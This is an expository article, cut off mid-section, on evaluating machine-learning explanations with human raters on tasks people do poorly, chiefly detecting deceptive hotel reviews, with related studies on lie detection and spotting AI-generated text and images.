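# Using human judgement to evaluate model explanations when people cannot do the task: deceptive reviews and similar cases

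## How explanations are judged by people, and where that fails

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is information about why the model gave that output, such as highlighted words, similar past examples or a written reason. Researchers often test explanations by showing them to ordinary people and asking whether they make sense. This test is inexpensive and reasonable for many tasks, but it assumes that people know the right answer and what counts as evidence for it, which isn't true for some tasks.

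Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, encountered such a task while testing AXPLR, a method for explaining programs that sort texts into two categories. They tested it on phone messages (spam or not), Amazon clothing reviews (positive or negative) and hotel reviews (genuine or deceptive). For the first two, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and showed them the word patterns and phrases used in the explanations. Five workers rated each item on a five-point scale, from definitely positive to definitely negative, or from definitely spam to definitely not. An explanation counted as better when the workers' average answers tracked the method's scores more closely.

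Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left the hotel reviews out of this test because lay people in an earlier experiment had labelled only about 55 per cent of such reviews correctly, where guessing gives 50. They therefore did not trust lay people to judge the explanations either. This assumes that people who cannot reliably label a review also cannot reliably judge a piece of evidence about it. Whether that assumption is sound depends on what the explanations consist of and what the ratings are supposed to measure.

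### From word weights to highlights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. An algorithm first fits it to correctly labeled training texts. The simplest useful kind is the linear classifier, in which training gives each word in the vocabulary a number called its weight. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of the words in it, plus a constant, and the sign of the total determines the category. The output is sign(**w** · **x** + *b*), where **x** records which words occur, regardless of their order, **w** holds their weights and *b* is the constant.

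Here is an invented review: "My husband loved Chicago. Small bathroom, great location." Suppose that positive weights point towards "deceptive" and negative ones towards "genuine", and that training produced these values:

| Word | Weight | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.2 | dark red |
| my | +0.7 | red |
| husband | +0.5 | light red |
| location | −0.6 | green |
| bathroom | −0.5 | light green |
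| small | −0.4 | light green |
| loved, great | 0 | none |

The red words add up to +2.4 and the green ones to −1.5. Adding a constant of −0.1 gives a total of +0.8. This is above zero, so the program labels the review deceptive. A common variant, logistic regression, also turns the total into a probability, here 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69 per cent.

The numbers are made up, but the directions are real. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, trained linear classifiers on 400 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 400 fake ones they paid people to write. In their best classifier, "chicago" was the strongest sign of deception, followed by "my", with "husband" lower on the list. The signs of a genuine review included "location", "bathroom" and "small".

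A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it pushed the model towards its output. The colours follow the display that Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used in their experiments. Only the ten most important words are marked, with red for deceptive, green for genuine, and a darker shade for a larger weight.

A linear classifier's attributions are the terms of its sum, but a bare list of them can mislead. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed AXPLR for this reason, to explain a classifier that adds up weights for short patterns instead of single words. In their example, a restaurant review contains the phrase "nothing better than hot sausages". A positive word ("better") adds 1.2 towards a positive label, and "hot sausages" adds 0.5. "Nothing" subtracts 0.4, "nothing" followed by a positive word subtracts 0.9, and a constant subtracts 0.1.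 The total is +0.3, barely positive. A ranked list would put "better" first, although the two patterns containing "nothing" more than cancel it and "hot sausages" makes the total positive. AXPLR treats the patterns as arguments that support or attack one another, and adjusts their scores to reflect these relations before ranking them.

Large neural networks have no such table of word weights. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes words from the text, records how the network's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the attributions. These weights only approximate the network's behaviour around that one text, so a LIME highlight can misrepresent the network, unlike the terms of a linear model, which are the exact amounts it adds to produce its output.

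### Where the right answer comes from

Most of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, has experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and judges the explanations by how well the experts do that work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts approve, reject or escalate real online purchases. They scored the analysts by the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would have cost the merchant; nobody's opinion of the explanations affected the score. The loss was 8.9 per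 cent when the analysts saw only the model's risk score, between 9.7 and 11.6 per cent when they also saw explanations from one of three established methods, and 9 per cent when the explanations named randomly picked features. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, explanations had appeared to help, but that experiment had raised the proportion of fraud from the real 15 per cent to 50 per cent and counted correct decisions without regard to the money at stake. Even a test with real experts and real data can therefore be inconclusive if its scoring doesn't match the aims of the job.

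Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it, which makes it cheaper and opens a larger pool of subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim give several designs for it:

- A participant sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- A participant sees an input and an explanation, and has to predict the model's output.
- A participant sees an input, an explanation and the output, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

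The prediction design and the choice between two explanations sit at the same level, but they differ in what counts as a correct answer. In the prediction design, the correct answer is whatever the model output, true or false, so participants can be scored fairly even if they have no idea which hotel reviews are fake. The choice between two explanations has no correct answer outside the participant's own sense of quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". The AXPLR ratings are closer to this second case, because Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the workers' answers as the standard for measuring the method's scores. An accuracy of 55 per cent therefore invalidated this design, though it need not invalidate every design with lay participants.

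Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features the explanation needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have already shown that the type of model in question is understandable, so the case for the formula rests on those earlier experiments. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses the term differently, for checks on how well an explanation reflects the model, regardless of what people find understandable. The survey also notes that researchers on language models rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation because it takes so much time. In practice, explanations of text classifiers are therefore mostly evaluated with a formula or by lay participants.

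### Plausible, faithful, useful

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call an explanation plausible if it agrees with human judgement, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Usefulness, which is how much an explanation improves what a person can do, is separate from both. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) measured usefulness directly by counting how many hotel reviews people labelled correctly with and without help from a model.

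A highlight can be faithful to the classifier and still look wrong to a reader, as the word "Chicago" shows. Every hotel in the collection is in Chicago, and any guest might mention the city, so a reader who sees its name in dark red as the chief reason for suspicion will probably conclude that the software is broken. Yet the highlight is faithful, since the classifier does put its largest weight on that word. The pattern also makes sense. Ott and colleagues print a fake review that names Chicago three times, next to a genuine one that never does. Lai and colleagues' explanation is that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places.

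Suppose a second explanation of the same prediction highlighted "fantastic" and "BEAUTIFUL", which also occur in that fake review. Many readers would accept it at once, because gushing praise looks insincere. If the model gives those words hardly any weight, the explanation is plausible but false. Raters would probably still prefer it, and a developer who chose explanation methods by these ratings would choose the one that misdescribes the model.

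An explanation's usefulness doesn't depend simply on either property. Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering graduate students who had just practised on hotel reviews. All 12 who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why the words were marked, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A rule learned that way could still help someone spot fakes, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that plausibility may be unnecessary for teaching, since a person can apply a pattern without knowing why it holds. They think plausibility is more necessary when the model advises someone who makes the final decision, because a baffling explanation of a correct prediction may lead that person to distrust the model and decide wrongly.

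A low rating is also hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. If a reader rejects "Chicago" as an explanation, the explanation may misreport the model. Or the explanation may be accurate, but the model has picked up a quirk of its training data (the city's name is unlikely to help much with hotels in Boston). Or the model may have found a genuine pattern that the reader has never noticed. This last cause rarely applies to clothing reviews, because any fluent reader knows what "disappointed" implies about a purchase. With hotel reviews it is always a real possibility, and the rating alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the other two.

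### Tasks that copy people and tasks that don't

The difference between clothing reviews and hotel reviews reflects a broader difference between tasks. Lai and Tan point out that in object recognition, human performance can count as the upper bound, and engineers design models to imitate it. Bail decisions and deception detection, by contrast, are hard for people, and a model fitted to enough data can sometimes pick up patterns that people overlook or would find counterintuitive. Lai and colleagues later named these two modes "emulating" and "discovering".

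In practice, emulation and discovery tasks differ in where their labels come from. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects or judging sentiment, the labels come from people, so a typical annotator is right almost by definition. Lai and colleagues remark that if a model beats people at such a task, researchers usually suspect that it has overfitted, that is, learned peculiarities of the dataset. In a discovery task the labels come from events, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail, how popular a message became, or whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel. People have no special authority over such facts. The models that Lai and colleagues trained labelled 86 and 91 per cent of held-out hotel reviews correctly, far more than lay readers do, though the fakes were a narrow set, commissioned for 20 hotels in one city. Lai and colleagues add that the two modes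 are ends of a continuum, since a model that emulates experts may still show a novice something new.

Explanations also serve different purposes in the two modes. An explanation mainly helps developers find faults in the model when people already know the answer, but it might teach people something when they don't. Experiments on whether explanations improve human decisions tend to use discovery tasks because people need little help with the others. Explanations could therefore help most on the tasks where lay people are least able to judge their quality.

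Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, gives an argument that supports Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's inference from how well people label to how well they judge evidence. Tan draws on the psychologists Wilson and Keil's idea that explaining requires deeper understanding than predicting. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Someone who can explain it could probably also predict what happens when a given part of the engine fails. If explaining is harder than predicting, people who cannot label hotel reviews are unlikely to be good judges of the reasons for the labels.

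The argument has a gap, because Tan is writing about people who produce explanations, while the AXPLR workers only had to recognise evidence, which may be easier. Someone could know one or two reliable cues and still misjudge most whole reviews. But leaving out the hotel reviews was right, because a researcher relying on such knowledge would have to show that the raters had it, and an accuracy of 55 per cent gives no reason to presume they did.

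The same argument also applies to emulation tasks, because people who can label a text may not be able to identify the evidence for the label. Tan cites classic psychological work showing that people's reports of their own reasoning were highly inaccurate, and observes that people readily explain wrong labels and give explanations for tasks they do badly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni kept spam detection in their rating test because people are generally good at it, but their workers' agreement on which word patterns indicated spam was barely above chance, probably because words like "win" and "call" also appear in ordinary messages.

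## How well people detect deceptive reviews unaided

The hotel reviews that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left out of their rating test come from a collection that Ott and colleagues began in 2011 and that many later researchers used as a benchmark. Earlier researchers had sometimes treated near-identical copies of a review as deceptive, but plagiarism software can find those, and they probably have little in common with invented reviews. Ott and colleagues wanted reviews that were certain to be fake, so they commissioned their own.

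### Building the collection

Ott and colleagues picked the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor and offered workers on Mechanical Turk one dollar for a fake review. Each worker had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a review that seemed to come from a customer. The review had to sound realistic and portray the hotel positively. Workers had to be in the United States, could submit only one review and had at most 30 minutes. The researchers rejected reviews that were plagiarised, unintelligible, shorter than 150 characters or about the wrong hotel. After about two weeks they had 400 fake reviews, 20 per hotel, averaging 116 words.

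For the genuine half, they collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They excluded reviews that had fewer than five stars, were not in English or were under 150 characters, along with 1,607 by first-time reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be spam. They then drew 20 reviews per hotel from the remaining 2,124, matching the distribution of lengths in the fakes.

The "deceptive" label is more reliable than the "truthful" one. The deceptive reviews were written as fakes, but nobody checked that the TripAdvisor reviewers had really stayed at the hotels. Ott and colleagues reduced the risk of fakes among the TripAdvisor reviews by using popular hotels, where one more glowing review does little for business, so spammers have less reason to post one.

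*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) extended the collection to negative reviews, which a business might commission against a competitor. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the extension consists of 400 fake reviews from Mechanical Turk and 400 genuine ones from six sites, including Expedia, TripAdvisor and Yelp. The full collection therefore has 1,600 reviews.

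### Three students and 160 reviews

Ott and colleagues first tried to measure human ability on Mechanical Turk, but some workers seemed to click at random, presumably because they earned more per hour if they didn't read the reviews. The researchers instead used three unpaid undergraduate volunteers. Each student judged all 40 reviews for each of the same four hotels, 160 in total, half of them fake.

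| Judge | Accuracy | Genuine reviews recognised (of 80) | Fakes caught (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 61.9% | 70 | 29 |
| Second student | 56.9% | 76 | 15 |
| Third student | 53.1% | 56 | 29 |
| Majority vote | 58.1% | 74 | 19 |
| "Fake" if any student said so | 60.6% | 48 | 49 |

Only the first student did better than luck can easily explain. Someone who tossed a coin for every review would land at least as far from 50 per cent as the first student about three times in a thousand, as the second about one time in ten, and as the third about half the time.

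All three students showed truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than they are. The second student called only 19 of the 160 reviews fake and recognised nearly every genuine review, as anyone who calls almost everything genuine will. Accuracy therefore depends on both how well a person can tell the reviews apart and how readily they call one fake. A later section recalculates the students' ability with the bias removed. The bias doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. When Ott and colleagues repeated the test and told the judges beforehand what share of the reviews was fake, the bias shrank but accuracy stayed about the same.

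Pooling the answers didn't help much either. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters if each is right more often than not and they make different mistakes. The students shared a tendency to answer "genuine", so the majority vote caught just 19 fakes and scored below the best student. Counting a review as fake whenever at least one student judged it fake removed the bias almost entirely, but accuracy was still only 60.6 per cent.

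The three students also agreed only slightly more often than chance on which reviews were fake. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, was 0.11, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had been picking up the same real signal, even a weak one, they should have agreed somewhat more often on the reviews where it was strong.

Three students are a small sample, but later experiments had similar results. In 2019, Lai and Tan's participants labelled 51.1 per cent of the hotel reviews correctly without help from a model, and in a 2022 tutorial experiment unaided participants averaged between 5.2 and 5.7 correct answers out of 10. Negative reviews may be slightly easier to judge. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* reports human accuracy of 61 per cent on the negative reviews and 57 per cent on the positive ones.

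### What the classifiers pick up

Simple programs do far better than people on the same collection. Ott and colleagues trained theirs on the reviews of 16 hotels and tested them on those of the other four, rotating the hotels until every review had been used for testing. The programs therefore couldn't succeed by memorising facts about particular hotels.

The simplest classifier counted only parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and pronouns, and reached 73.0 per cent accuracy. One based on 80 psychological and linguistic word categories reached 76.8 per cent, and one that counted individual words reached 88.4 per cent. The best combination used word categories, single words and pairs of adjacent words, and reached 89.8 per cent. Other researchers later raised this to 91.2 per cent by adding features of sentence structure. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* reports that standard word-based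 classifiers also far outperformed human judges on the negative reviews.

The weights suggest how fake reviews differ from genuine ones. Besides "bathroom" and "location", the signs of a genuine review include other concrete and spatial words ("floor", "on") and prices. Fake reviews contain more superlatives and say more about the circumstances of the stay, such as a vacation or business trip. Ott and colleagues connect this to reality monitoring, a psychological theory that memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than memories of imagined ones. Someone who has never seen the hotel can more easily invent a reason for the trip, such as an anniversary, than describe the size of the bathroom.

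Other cues contradict earlier psychological findings about lying. Liars in those studies used "I" and "my" less, apparently to distance themselves from the lie, and expressed more negative emotion. The fake hotel reviews use these words more and express more positive emotion. Ott and colleagues suspect that the writers put themselves in the story to sound credible. The writers were positive because they had been assigned to promote the hotel. A reader who applied the older findings to these reviews would have misread both cues.

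The comparison with people is also unequal, because each classifier learned from 640 labelled reviews before its test, whereas the students got no training examples. A reader can't learn from a single review that fakes in this collection name Chicago unusually often. So the gap between about 57 and about 90 per cent shows that the texts contain usable patterns which untrained readers miss, but not that people can't learn them.

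### Deception or the source of the text

It is also unclear whether the patterns have much to do with deception. In the Ott collection, paid crowdworkers wrote all the fake reviews, and they had probably never visited the hotels. The genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor and similar sites, and their writers presumably had stayed there. The two classes therefore differ in honesty, but also in who wrote them, on which site, for what reward and with what knowledge of the hotel. A classifier can use any of these differences to improve its accuracy.

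Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, raise this objection and suggest that the linguistic differences may reflect knowledge of the property. They call hotel reviews "a stark outlier" because automated methods usually detect deception with 64 to 80 per cent accuracy. This discrepancy is a reason for suspicion, though hotel reviews could also be unusually easy for another reason.

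Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, tested the objection directly, using smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Owners wrote about the phones they liked most and least, and were randomly assigned to give either their real opinion or its opposite. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones from brands they had never owned. The researchers then added Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating. This let them train classifiers on pairs of review sets that differed in honesty alone, or in honesty together with ownership, the source of the text, or both.

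| Difference between fake and genuine reviews | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honesty and source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88.1% | 87.8% |

The last row has the same structure as the Ott collection, and its accuracy is close to the 89.8 per cent on hotels. When owners on Prolific write both the fake and the genuine reviews, accuracy falls from about 38 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing to 10 points above it for positive reviews and 20 for negative ones. Soldner and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate truthful Prolific reviews from Amazon reviews. They assumed the Amazon reviews were truthful too, yet the classifier did almost as well as those in the third row. Its cues included commas and the word "smartphone", both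 more frequent in the Prolific reviews.

Soldner and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can get around Amazon's verification, so some of the supposedly genuine reviews may be fake. This would make the comparisons that use Amazon reviews less reliable, but it wouldn't affect the first row, where every text comes from Prolific. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote an honest and a dishonest review of a product or hotel they knew. A classifier couldn't tell these apart at all. It could tell the honest reviews from ones that other people had made up about products or hotels they didn't know, but not very well.

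This evidence makes it hard to read the 89.8 per cent as a measure of how visible deception is. It doesn't show exactly how much of that figure comes from the source of the text, because Soldner and colleagues studied reviews of phones rather than hotels and used a different classifier. A lay person who rejects "Chicago" as evidence of deception is wrong about the Ott collection, where the word does predict the label, but may be right that it has little to do with lying. A researcher who treats the classifier as correct and the lay person as ignorant assumes that predicting the label is the same task as recognising lies.

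### Reviews that Yelp filtered out

If classifiers trained on the Ott collection had learned to recognise deception, they should also work on fakes from a real platform. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, using reviews of Chicago-area hotels and restaurants. Yelp uses a secret algorithm to remove suspicious reviews from a business's main listing, but keeps them publicly readable. Mukherjee and colleagues treated the filtered reviews as fake and the others as genuine.

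They first repeated Ott and colleagues' experiment on the original hotel reviews and got 87.8 per cent accuracy using single words. They then trained and tested the same kind of classifier on Yelp's four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, again with equal numbers of each class, and got 67.6 per cent. When they trained on the crowdworkers' fakes and tested on Yelp reviews, accuracy fell to between 52.7 and 54.9 per cent, even for the same 20 hotels. These classifiers caught only about a third of the filtered reviews, roughly the same share as the students caught of the crowdworkers' fakes.

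Part of the reason is that fake and genuine reviews are more alike on Yelp than in the Ott collection. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word occurs in fake and genuine reviews using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use every word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. The divergence was 0.274 for the Ott collection and 0.125 for the comparable Yelp hotel reviews. They conclude that the crowdworkers were poor fakers because they knew little about the hotels and had only a dollar to gain, while people who fake reviews commercially know the business and take care to sound like customers.

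Another possible explanation is that Yelp's labels are partly wrong. Nobody outside the company knows how the filter works, and nobody independently established which reviews were fake. Mukherjee and colleagues defend the labels by citing the reviewers' behaviour. People whose reviews were filtered tended to post many reviews in a day, repeat their own wording and give ratings far from everyone else's, and a classifier that used such behaviour along with the words reached about 86 per cent. This is some evidence that the filter catches real spammers, but the same result would also be expected if the filter relied on these behaviours and removed some honest but unusual reviewers too.

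Whichever explanation is right, high accuracy on the Ott collection does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. If the behavioural findings hold up, much of the useful evidence about a fake review also lies outside its text. For example, a platform can see how many reviews an account posted yesterday, but a lay annotator or classifier given only the text of one review can't.

### Reviews written by language models

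Language models can now write fake reviews in place of crowdworkers. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write reviews of home and kitchen products. They told it to use a casual tone, vary the length and include occasional typing errors, because such errors are common in genuine Amazon reviews. They mixed 25 of these reviews with 25 genuine ones and asked 288 adults in the United Kingdom to say which were genuine and which were fake.

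The participants got 50.8 per cent right. They recognised 65.8 per cent of the genuine reviews and caught 35.8 per cent of the fakes, so they had the same truth bias as Ott and colleagues' students. More confident participants weren't more accurate. There is also little sign of a skilled minority, because individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and guessing on 50 reviews would give about 7. The experiment's main limit is that it used only 50 reviews. Many people judged each one, so the result is precise for those reviews but less precise for other products or other instructions to the model.

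Meng and colleagues also found that star ratings influenced their participants' judgements most. People tended to call enthusiastic reviews fake. The higher the rating, the more often they caught a fake (a correlation of 0.75) and the more often they rejected a genuine review (a correlation of −0.72 between the rating and their accuracy on genuine reviews). Suspicion of praise helped them on the fake half of the test but hurt them on the genuine half, so it was of almost no use overall. An explanation that highlighted gushing adjectives would probably still have convinced these readers.

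Language models did no better than people when Meng and colleagues gave them the same test. Seven models that ranked among the best in March 2025 scored between 35.6 and 50 per cent. Grok-3 classified every review as genuine, and o1 identified its own fakes once in 75 attempts. The models tended to classify longer reviews as genuine, which works poorly on this set because the fakes averaged 66 words and the genuine reviews 36. All seven models have successors, so these scores are weak evidence about what current models can do.

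Detectors trained on labelled examples can do much better, at least against older text generators. In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?*, Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues trained two neural networks on a collection of 40,000 reviews, half from Amazon and half generated by GPT-2 and ULMFiT, two language models of the late 2010s. Both detectors labelled about 96 per cent of the test reviews correctly. This result is compatible with the poor scores that Meng and colleagues found, because the two tests differ in both the detectors' training and the quality of the fakes. Meng and colleagues also cite studies in which detectors failed on text from a language model absent from their training data, much as the classifiers trained on crowdworkers' fakes failed on Yelp.

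Older machine-written reviews didn't always convince people. Before showing any explanations, Shajalal and colleagues asked 12 master's students to rate the authenticity of three fakes from one to five stars. The first two averaged below two stars, and students complained of repetition and irrelevant details, such as the supposed buyer's age and job. The third averaged 3.6, and several students found it realistic because it was short. The test included no genuine reviews, so the low ratings for the first two may reflect general suspicion as much as skill.

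The labels in these experiments record the source of the text, so source is no longer a confound. Meng and colleagues asked whether a person or a machine had written each review, and a correct answer to that question may be wrong about whether the review is honest. A review would count as fake if a guest who really stayed at a hotel had a language model write it, and as genuine if a crowdworker made up the stay and wrote it unaided.

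## Other tasks on which people do little better than chance

People also do little better than chance on tasks other than detecting deceptive reviews. How much this matters for testing explanations depends on how researchers know the right answer. They may have created the material themselves, as Ott and colleagues did by commissioning fake reviews. The answer may be in a record that the judges don't see, such as a patient's file, or it may become known only after the judgement, as when people predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again. For some tasks, nobody can supply the answer during the evaluation.

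### Lies told in experiments

In a typical lie-detection experiment, researchers ask people to lie or tell the truth, so the researchers know which statements are false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements without training or aids such as a polygraph. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of the true statements and 47 per cent of the lies.

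Accuracy varied little between experiments. Most of the very high and very low averages came from experiments with few judgements, where luck has more influence. After allowing for luck, Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between experiments. If true accuracy follows a bell curve, it lies between 45 and 63 per cent in about 95 per cent of experiments. There is therefore unlikely to be a common situation in which untrained people detect lies well.

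Bond and DePaulo nevertheless call the ability "nontrivial", because it is larger, relative to the variation between judges, than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. An accuracy of 54 per cent can reflect a real but weak ability. But a researcher who scored explanations against these judges' verdicts would be relying on verdicts that were wrong nearly half the time.

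The judges were less accurate with silent video than with written transcripts, and about as accurate with transcripts as with sound. Being unable to see or hear the speaker therefore probably doesn't explain why written lies are hard to detect.

Bond and DePaulo excluded experiments that gave judges systematic aids, so we can't tell from their figures whether help from a model would make a difference. Kleinberg and Verschuere tested this with lies about future plans. They asked some people on Prolific to describe their most important activity of the coming week, and others to pretend that another participant's activity was theirs. The 1,640 usable statements therefore came from one website and covered the same range of activities whether they were true or false. A classifier that counted words in 93 categories labelled 69 per cent of held-out statements correctly, about 20 points below the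 accuracy of the best classifier on the Ott collection.

Kleinberg and Verschuere then had 586 people rate the held-out statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group worked alone. For the other two groups, the slider started at the classifier's estimate. One of these groups could move it anywhere, and the other by at most 10 points.

| Who judged | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truthful statements recognised |
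|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

People who were free to overrule the classifier lost all of its advantage. Their verdicts matched the classifier's on 47 per cent of the statements. They so seldom called anything a lie that the figure would have been about the same if they had ignored the classifier. The group with the 10-point limit did better mainly because its members could reverse only the classifier's least certain decisions.

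Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that people would notice implausible details that a word count misses, such as a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, where it doesn't run. They found no sign of this, even among the 101 statements on which the classifier was almost undecided. People who could overrule the classifier were right on 49 per cent of those statements, and the classifier was right on 56 per cent. The judges may have known too little about the writers' lives to spot anything odd.

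These judges saw the classifier's estimate but no explanation of it, and Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest adding one in future work. They also describe an earlier experiment on hotel reviews in which judges saw the predicted label and the review's score on each word category. The judges barely improved accuracy, which was 95.1 per cent with them and 94.9 per cent for the best model alone.

### Text and images made by AI

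Researchers who generate material with AI also know its source for certain. Readers' near-chance scores on reviews written by language models are typical of text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments from 2025 and 2026, 17 of which reported no confident evidence that people do better than chance at identifying AI-generated material. Accuracy was clearly above 50 per cent in all three results for voices, three of seven for images, and only two of 24 for text.

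The count for text probably understates how well people do, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters instead of the number of judgements. In one experiment, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. Because there were only two raters, this method doesn't count even that result as clearly above chance. Larger experiments still support the general conclusion that people do little better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged whether a person or a machine had written pieces of news, and their average scores for the two kinds were almost identical.

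People who often use language models for writing can be much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57 per cent of the AI-written articles as AI-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human-written ones. They were still confident in their judgements, averaging 4 on a five-point scale. The other five, who often used the models for writing, identified 93 per cent of the AI-written articles and misjudged no more than 4 per cent of the human-written ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tested, only Pangram, a commercial program, was about as accurate.

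The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The inexperienced freelancers took any unusual word as a sign of AI and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences. The experienced ones knew which words the models overused and that human writers make more grammatical errors. An explanation that correctly cited flawless grammar as a sign of AI would probably have looked wrong to the first group. Russell and colleagues didn't test this, since they collected explanations from the freelancers but didn't show them any from a detector.

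Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose four of them because they resembled the first, who had done extremely well. Their accuracy held up on new articles, so it wasn't luck, but it may not last as models change. One of the five caught at least 87 per cent of the AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro's articles had also been altered to sound more human.

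With images, the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose:

- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used 120 deliberately difficult images and found 54 per cent accuracy.
- Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online game and found 62 per cent.
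- In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76 per cent of AI-generated images and 74 per cent of photographs. Accuracy on individual AI-generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent.

Portraits can be easier still. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults judged 85 per cent of portraits correctly, with averages of 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties and 65.9 per cent for those in their sixties. The participants were volunteers, many of whom found the test through social media, so they may have been unusually good at it. On almost the same set of portraits, 19 AI models scored between 58.3 and 92.8 per cent. To know whether lay people are near chance on a set of AI-generated images, a researcher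 therefore needs to test similar people on the same images.

Kim and colleagues also had each model give a one-sentence reason for every verdict. About half of the 3,738 reasons mentioned excessive smoothness. Verdicts with this reason were 24 percentage points more accurate than average on AI-generated portraits, but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the verdict is usually "AI" when the reason mentions smoothness. Among verdicts of "AI", those that mentioned smoothness were still 12 points more accurate than the rest. Smoothness is therefore some evidence that a face is AI-generated, though this doesn't establish that it produced the verdict.

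The human participants reported similar cues. About two thirds said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, but this had no clear relation to their accuracy. Of the nine visual cues on their checklist, only texture was associated with better scores after Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device. Nobody in the experiment rated the models' reasons, but lay raters would probably have favoured the cues they use themselves, most of which didn't help them.

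### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Medical images can contain information that doctors don't look for and may be unable to see. In 2018, researchers announced a neural network that could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which doctors photograph to look for disease. The network's area under the curve was 0.97. This is the probability that it ranks a random pair of images, one from each sex, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained their own network on a similar task and got 82.9 per cent accuracy.

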